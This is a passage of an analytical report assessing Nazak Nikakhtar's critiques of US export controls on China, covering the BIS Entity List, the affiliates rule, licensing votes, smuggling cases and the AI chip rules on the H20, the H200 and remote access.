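Nikakhtar would borrow a test from antidumping law, which she worked on earlier in her career. A listed company that owned 25% of another firm would count as controlling it, and one that owned 5% would count as affiliated with it. BIS would list as many of these firms as it could find. For looser ties, such as shared directors, family links or a close supplier relationship, a regulation would list the affiliates automatically without naming them, and exporters would have to identify them. These rules would apply only in China and other countries of concern.

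Her main example is Honor, the phone brand that Huawei sold in November 2020. She says her approach would let BIS list Honor immediately. But Huawei said when it sold Honor that it would keep no shares, so the ownership percentages wouldn't cover Honor. She would have to rely on the looser ties, which are harder to prove. BIS didn't need a new rule to list Honor, since the committee that manages the list can add a company by majority vote on reasonable suspicion. Around the turn of 2024, the committee still hadn't added Honor.

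In September 2025, BIS adopted a narrower version of her idea. Its Affiliates Rule extends the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties together own at least 50%, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). If a listed company owned 30% of a battery maker, Nikakhtar would treat the battery maker as controlled by that company, but BIS's rule would not restrict it unless other listed parties owned another 20%. The rule also wouldn't cover Honor unless its new owners were on a list.

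The rule was in force for about six weeks before the Bureau of Industry and Security suspended it for a year in November 2025, during trade negotiations with Beijing. The suspension was due to end on November 9, 2026, but the bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs it through January 10, 2027. The suspension supports Nikakhtar's complaint that Washington trades security for commerce, although the White House's trade diplomacy did at least as much as corporate lobbying to stop the rule.

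A serious objection to broad listing is that exporters may not be able to comply with it. In June 2026, BIS fined the German manufacturer Bosch about $36 million because two subsidiaries had supplied Huawei without the licenses that the 2020 rule required. BIS said Bosch's small export control team lacked the expertise or resources to deal with that rule. A smaller company would struggle to trace 5% shareholdings and family ties among Chinese directors.

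Nikakhtar replies that many exporters know their markets well enough to judge, and that BIS could let those who are unsure get a certificate from the buyer. But she also argues that Beijing compels Chinese companies to evade American rules. If she is right, the certificate offers very little assurance, and the exporter's only safe choice is not to sell.

BIS would struggle as well. Applications involving listed Chinese companies rose from 5 in 2018 to 1,751 in 2021. BIS extracted its licensing data largely by hand from a system designed in 2006. The list included 787 Chinese entities at the end of 2023, but the data firm Kharon says it has identified tens of thousands that may meet the criteria for military buyers.

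The House staff answer that commercial databases can already map these corporate networks, and a strict enough standard would discourage many applications. But BIS staff would still have to decide the disputed cases. The bureau had lost many staff, and it added no one to the Entity List in the first half of 2026.

### Who gets a vote?

When departments disagree about a license, the case goes to an Operating Committee. A BIS official chairs it and makes the final decision in most cases, after hearing from Commerce, Defense, State and Energy. A department that objects has five days to appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, where each member has one vote.

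Nikakhtar says that BIS's assistant secretary, who chairs the advisory committee, can override the other departments. She wants each department to have one equal vote, with the National Security Council breaking ties. But the House staff say that the advisory committee already votes by majority and that BIS can decide alone one step lower, in the Operating Committee, where her reform makes more sense.

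It would directly change few decisions. In fiscal 2019, the Operating Committee received 380 applications and decided 179 without consensus. In 23 of those cases, the decision went against the majority of departments. That was about one in every 1,500 of the 34,207 applications BIS handled that year. The indirect effect could be larger, because officials who expect to lose have little reason to spend five days preparing an appeal.

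Letting the National Security Council break ties would move those decisions from BIS to the president's own staff. That would lead to more refusals only under a president who wanted them. Trump personally approved sales of Nvidia's H200, so his advisers would hardly have blocked them in a tie-break.

### No checks, no licenses

Nikakhtar says that end-use checks in China last only a few hours and that the Chinese commerce ministry controls them closely. She proposes that BIS issue no licenses for sensitive items until Beijing allows full checks as often as American officials want and BIS is satisfied that diversion has stopped.

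She points out that the same ministry lets Commerce officials carry out thorough audits in antidumping cases, and she sees no innocent explanation for the difference. A fairly obvious one is that a Chinese company that cooperates with an antidumping audit may get a lower tariff, while a company that opens its records to an end-use check mostly risks losing access to American goods. Still, her basic point holds. If nobody can verify a license condition, BIS is relying on the buyer's promise and has to decide whether it would accept the sale if the buyer broke it.

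The proposal would amount to an embargo on sensitive goods for as long as Beijing refused. It also wouldn't cover buyers who never apply for a license.

### Smuggling

In 2023 Nikakhtar warned that Chinese buyers were getting controlled goods through intermediaries and that enforcement in China was nearly impossible. Later cases support much of her warning. In July 2025, the American software company Cadence admitted to supplying chip design tools without a license to an alias of a listed Chinese military university. Cadence agreed to $140 million in penalties and forfeitures.

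The biggest cases have involved AI chips. In a joint statement on November 16, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said that prosecutors under the Trump administration had charged 17 defendants in six investigations with smuggling semiconductors worth billions of dollars. These figures count charges rather than convictions, and they leave out smugglers who weren't caught.

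Nobody has a good estimate of how many chips are smuggled into China. Researchers at CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. BIS approved about six times that median for legal sale in the six months to May 2026. If even a fraction of those chips arrive, licensing decisions may matter more than smuggling, except for the most advanced chips, which BIS won't license.

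The most prominent investigation concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Commerce opened the case in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and BIS agents visited the company with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead. Prosecutors had charged neither Megaspeed nor Nvidia by November 11, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026).

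BIS's freedom to investigate is in dispute. YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026) reported that investigators had to clear contact with Nvidia through Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, after Nvidia's lawyer called him. YAC News is a minor outlet, and the two departments said that public reporting on the case contained inaccuracies but did not list them. If the report is right, it would be a better example of the industry influence Nikakhtar describes than anything in her own testimony.

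The government hasn't publicly confirmed that Megaspeed's chips reached China. Bloomberg's *US to Tighten Controls If Chips Reached China, Hassett Says* (2026) reports that Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to Trump, said controls would be "tightened up" if they had. BIS had already begun requiring licenses for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes this requirement, which is part of a wider rule on remote access.

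Megaspeed fits only part of Nikakhtar's diagnosis. More investigators might have exposed the suspected route sooner, but full access to buyers in China wouldn't have, because the route ran through a friendly country whose police helped with the end-use check. Congress gave BIS an extra $44 million for enforcement in fiscal 2026, and the bureau has asked for another $215 million for 2027, enough to more than double its enforcement team.

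## How does her criticism apply to the AI chip rules since 2022?

On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved closer to the policy Nikakhtar favors. It had mostly restricted named Chinese companies, but now it required a license to send any buyer in China the most powerful AI chips, such as Nvidia's A100 and H100, or the machines for making advanced chips. Americans also needed a license to help Chinese factories make such chips.

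In her May 2023 House testimony, *Reviewing the Bureau of Industry and Security, Part I*, Nikakhtar called the AI chip rules weak and "unable to materially slow" China's progress in leading-edge chips. She blamed gaps in the rules, which BIS has since only partly closed.

### The gaps she listed

Nikakhtar said a Chinese company could avoid the license requirement by incorporating abroad. In October 2023, BIS made the requirement for AI chips depend on where the buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters. A company registered in Singapore with a parent in Beijing then needed a license too, although BIS had to address the issue again in 2026.

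Her most accurate warning was that companies on the Entity List could get foreign-made chips through Chinese companies that weren't on it. Sophgo, an unlisted Chinese chip designer, later ordered chips from TSMC that ended up in Huawei's Ascend AI processors. US officials told Gregory Allen, a researcher at the think tank CSIS, that TSMC had made more than two million of these chips.

BIS added 140 Chinese entities to the Entity List in December 2024 and Sophgo a month later. But the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) found that ChangXin Memory Technologies, which leads China's work on advanced memory, was still unlisted and could buy American chipmaking tools. Some factories tied to Huawei were also unlisted.

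The 2022 rules also left a gap in the controls on chipmaking tools. They restricted equipment for making processors at 14 or 16 nanometers and below (smaller numbers mean newer generations), but Nikakhtar pointed out that most of the same equipment, with minor adjustments, can make both older and newer chips. In December 2024, BIS began controlling some of these dual-purpose tools. It also restricted multi-patterning, in which a factory exposes the same layer several times to draw finer lines than its machine can draw in one pass. For much other equipment, the license requirement still depends on the buyer and what it plans to make.

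Her complaint that Americans could work in China's older-generation plants still applies. She thought the skills they passed on would also help with newer chips. The Congressional Research Service lists older-generation technology and staff training among the things China can still access.

She also objected that BIS had exempted some manufacturers for at least a year. The exemptions mainly benefited foreign companies with factories in China, such as South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix. BIS extended their exemptions in 2023, then announced in September 2025 that it would end them on December 31. It reportedly replaced them with annual licenses, which give Washington more control but still let the factories import equipment.

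Her list left out the gap that mattered most for AI chips, which was that the 2022 limit applied only to chips that combined high computing power with a fast connection to other chips. Nvidia slowed the connection to 400 gigabytes per second, below the limit of 600, and sold the resulting chips, the A800 and H800, to China. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model.

BIS closed this gap in October 2023 by measuring a chip's total performance and its performance relative to its size. Nvidia responded with the H20, which had less computing power but a lot of fast memory. Nikakhtar could fairly say this proved her general point that companies exploit narrow rules. But one of her remedies, abolishing an exception for products not "specially designed" for a controlled purpose, wouldn't have stopped the A800, because that chip performed below the limit. Stopping it would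 have required a much broader control on AI chips.

She also didn't list high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to AI processors. According to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, Chinese companies could still buy massive volumes of it until BIS imposed country-wide restrictions in December 2024.

### Older chips

Nikakhtar also thought the rules ignored the hundreds of billions of dollars China was spending on factories for older chips. These chips, at 22 nanometers and above, go into cars, appliances and weapons. She expected the extra output to push down world prices and drive American, Taiwanese and South Korean manufacturers out of the market, leaving them less money to develop new chips.

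To show what was at stake, she said older chips brought in about 95% of the industry's revenue. That can't be right, because TSMC, which had more than half of the contract chipmaking market, earned 53% of its 2022 wafer revenue from processes of 7 nanometers and below. Her figure would be more plausible as a share of units sold.

The warning was reasonable, and Washington has acted on it, mainly through tariffs. The tariff on Chinese chips rose to 50% in January 2025. That December, the Trump administration announced another, which starts at zero and rises in June 2027. These tariffs do little about Chinese chips that arrive inside finished products.

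Nikakhtar also wanted tighter export controls, so that China couldn't equip the factories. That would require the cooperation of Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies make many of the tools. As Wolf warned, allies won't adopt a control just to protect American industry, so she would have to persuade them that the older chips are a military risk too.

### Three legal fixes

Nikakhtar also wanted US rules to cover more products that contain American technology or depend on it. She proposed three changes, all for exports to China and other countries of concern.

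The de minimis rule sets how much controlled American content a foreign product can contain before the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) apply to it. The threshold is generally 25% for China and 10% for countries such as Iran and Cuba. If a German company builds a $1 million machine with $200,000 of controlled American parts, the EAR would apply under this rule to a sale to Iran but not to a sale to China.

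Nikakhtar would lower the threshold for sensitive items going to China, though she doesn't say how far. If it were 10%, the German company would have to check whether it needed a license, or replace enough American parts to get back under the threshold, which is the reaction Wolf worries about.

Her second proposed change was to broaden the foreign direct product rule, which can apply to a product with no American parts if its maker used American technology. When she testified, the general version of the rule covered only narrow categories of technology and products. She wanted it to cover any product made with controlled American technology if the product would be subject to controls in the United States. She modeled this on the broader version that BIS has used against Huawei since 2020.

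BIS partly addressed her criticism in December 2024. It extended the EAR to more foreign-made items, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). One part of the rule was meant to disrupt Huawei's network of Chinese suppliers, according to Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance*. BIS also cut the de minimis threshold to zero for some chipmaking tools that contain American chips. However, it exempted countries with similar controls, while South Korea and Singapore would need licenses until they adopted equivalent ones.

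There is a legal objection to going further. *Out of Control*, a comment in the Chicago Journal of International Law, argues that the expanding rule is increasingly in tension with international and American law, and that companies are unlikely to challenge it in court or to win if they do. On that view, the main limit on the rule is BIS's own restraint, and Nikakhtar wants BIS to be less restrained.

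Her third proposed change is a "see-through" rule. Under the State Department's rules for weapons, a controlled part stays controlled when someone builds it into a larger product. Under the EAR, control generally depends on the finished product instead. Nikakhtar's example is a gaming computer that contains a highly sensitive chip. If the computer itself isn't on the Commerce Control List, an exporter can usually send it to China without a license.

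BIS had already addressed this gap for AI chips. Its October 2022 rules included a separate control entry for computers containing the restricted chips, so an exporter couldn't avoid the license requirement by putting them in a server. The gap remains for other controlled chips. Closing it completely would be burdensome, because BIS might have to require export licenses for cars or medical scanners over a single component.

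### Did the 2022 rules slow China?

Nikakhtar was too pessimistic in part because she overrated China's position. She told the House that China was already ahead of the United States in capacity and capability at 10 nanometers and below. But Intel was mass-producing processors of roughly that class, while SMIC was making 7-nanometer chips in much smaller numbers.

China's output of AI chips has been small compared with its demand. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. The press later reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading model in 2026. Companies asked BIS for permission to send 3.4 million American chips to China. Some of those requests may have been speculative, but even a much smaller number would exceed what Huawei planned to make.

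The quality of Chinese chips was a problem too. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Warns Against Undermining U.S. AI Advantage in Nvidia-China Review* (2025), even the H20 significantly outperformed anything Chinese companies were mass-producing. Alan Estevez, who ran BIS under President Biden, said in January 2026 that access to computing power was still one of China's key constraints, according to Covington's *Estevez China Stands to Close Gap in Tech Race* (2026). The committee and Estevez both favor strict controls, but the rush for American chips suggests their assessments are right.

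Nikakhtar's criticism holds up better for chipmaking tools. The same House committee reported in October 2025 that Chinese companies had bought $38 billion of equipment from the five leading toolmakers in 2024, 66% more than in 2022. Most of these purchases were legal. Capstone's *The US’ Unprecedented Threat to Foreign Semiconductor Firms* adds that allied companies could still service tools in China when American companies couldn't. Without frequent maintenance, China's existing equipment would gradually get worse.

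Some in Congress now want to pass the proposed MATCH Act, which would press allies to match American controls and extend US rules further over foreign toolmakers. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also called for closing loopholes in the controls on sub-systems in chipmaking machines, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls*.

Others think the controls have been counterproductive. CSIS's *Export Controls* argues that they led China to speed up its efforts to become self-sufficient in chips. Nvidia went further, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says H20 export controls didn't stop China's AI progress*, and said China's AI had kept advancing while Washington blocked the H20 from April to July 2025. Three months is far too short to test that, especially since Chinese companies had been stocking up beforehand.

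The claim that export controls were "unable to materially slow" China was wrong about its supply of AI computing, partly because of the stricter rules of 2023 and 2024. It is closer to the truth for chipmaking, because the equipment China bought legally will keep producing chips for years.

### The H20 and the H200

The second Trump administration tightened the rules on the H20, then relaxed them. On April 9, 2025, it told Nvidia that it needed a license to export the chip to China. Asia Times describes this as part of Washington's response to Chinese retaliation over tariffs. That quarter, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s before the requirement and couldn't ship another $2.5 billion.

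In July the administration promised to grant the licenses. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said this was part of negotiations over Chinese rare earths, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers, former officials press Commerce over NVIDIA’s chip sales to China*. Fortune (2025) reported that Commerce began issuing them in August, and that Nvidia would give the US government 15% of its H20 revenue from China. The Congressional Research Service noted that the payments could violate the Constitution's ban on export taxes and a federal statute that prohibits BIS from charging fees for export licenses.

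The administration's main argument was that chip sales would make Chinese developers dependent on American technology, or, in Lutnick's words, "addicted to the American technology stack". In Li (2025), *National Security Experts Urge Lutnick to Stop Sales of Nvidia AI Chips*, Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett says that if China doesn't buy American chips, it will develop its own and could jump ahead. He thinks America can safely sell its weaker chips and keep the best ones. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, didn't want to leave the whole Chinese market to Huawei, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA H20 AI Chip Ban Was Lifted to Counter Huawei Rising Influence*. Nvidia said the H20 wouldn't improve anyone's military capabilities.

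Twenty former officials and policy experts disagreed in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to Secretary Lutnick on H20 Restrictions* (2025). They said the H20 was better than the banned H100 at inference (running a trained AI model). They expected the Chinese military to use the chips and the models running on them. They also argued that every H20 used scarce parts and factory capacity that could have gone to chips for American companies.

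Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* doubted the dependence argument for a different reason: Beijing was determined to become self-reliant. Beijing's behavior soon supported this. After Washington approved the H20, China raised security concerns about it and effectively blocked another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market.

The H200 rule of January 2026 allowed sales of a much stronger chip, but with more conditions. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) explains that the chip had to be on sale in the United States already, which excluded models designed only for export. Exporters also had to show that the sales wouldn't reduce supply for American customers, which partly addresses the letter's complaint about scarcity. The government took its share through a separate 25% tariff.

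Few chips have arrived. CSIS reports that Chinese customs officials told their agents in January that the H200 was "not permitted" to enter, and that Beijing told technology companies to halt their orders. In the spring, Lutnick testified that Nvidia had not finalized any sales, according to The Washington Times' *Air Force One diplomacy could reopen China*. The only later figures come from AlgeriaTech, a minor outlet, which says ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips by mid-August and kept most of them in Hong Kong.

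This weakens both sides' arguments. Hassett's policy can't make China dependent on chips that Beijing won't let in. Estevez warned that sales would help China close the gap in AI, but 20,000 chips won't help much. His warning would matter a lot more if Beijing allowed the imports, because BIS has already approved nearly 880,000 chips.

### Chinese companies outside China

A Chinese company can use chips without importing them, by buying them for a subsidiary abroad or renting time on them in someone else's data center.

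On May 31, 2026, BIS published guidance confirming that companies need a license to sell advanced AI chips to any business whose ultimate parent is based in China, wherever the business itself is. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that an 18-month gap might have let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips without licenses, but that Trump officials disputed whether it had existed. If the gap existed, BIS had let the first loophole on Nikakhtar's list reopen after closing it in 2023.

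Renting chips was harder to stop because BIS controls exports, and a rented chip never enters China. In January 2026, Gibson Dunn argued in *Trump Administration New Tariffs on and Export Licensing Requirements for Advanced Semiconductors* that restricting who may use a data center's services approached the limits of BIS's authority. The House had just passed a bill to give BIS clear authority over remote access, but the Senate had not.

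BIS went ahead with a new rule on November 16 under its existing powers, days after Nvidia's chief executive resigned amid the Megaspeed affair. The rule restricts chip exports to data centers that provide "significant volumes" of computing to companies from China and other countries under US arms embargoes, according to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). The Associated Press's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) adds that overseas data centers serving such companies must identify their end users.

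*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that data centers and chip exporters must also investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. This requirement is close to Nikakhtar's idea of making exporters trace Chinese affiliates, and it will be just as hard to comply with.

Trump suggested that Lutnick might have delayed restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China, which may explain why the rule came late. On November 29, Hassett said the government would also be stricter about selling the next generation of chips, according to Bloomberg.

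### What has she said about it?

Searches of Wiley's notices, interviews and hearings found no statement by Nikakhtar on the H20, the H200 or the 2026 chip rules, though she may have made one. She didn't sign the July 2025 letter. She gave several interviews after the 2024 election, which Wiley lists in *Nazak Nikakhtar Comments on President-Elect Trump's Trade Policies* (2024), but they came before these decisions.

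Her earlier principles suggest fairly clearly that she would oppose the H20 and H200 sales. She wanted BIS to refuse sensitive exports to China by default, and she complained of a "tech-for-cash scheme" in 2023, before the government was taking a share of the proceeds. She would probably support the May and November measures and say they should have come sooner.

Her one recent comment on China restrictions is about the Pentagon's list of problematic foreign universities, not AI chips. In *Hon. Nazak Nikakhtar Quoted by Kharon Regarding Updates to Pentagon's Section 1286* (2026), she says the government usually starts with narrow, easily defensible targets to gauge litigation risks and industry's reaction, then broadens the restrictions.

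That is a milder explanation of narrow rules than she gave Congress in 2023, when she blamed lobbying and said fear of lawsuits shouldn't influence the government at all. The milder explanation fits the AI chip rules from 2022 to 2024 quite well, but not those of 2025, when the administration relaxed the restrictions on the H20 as part of a trade deal.
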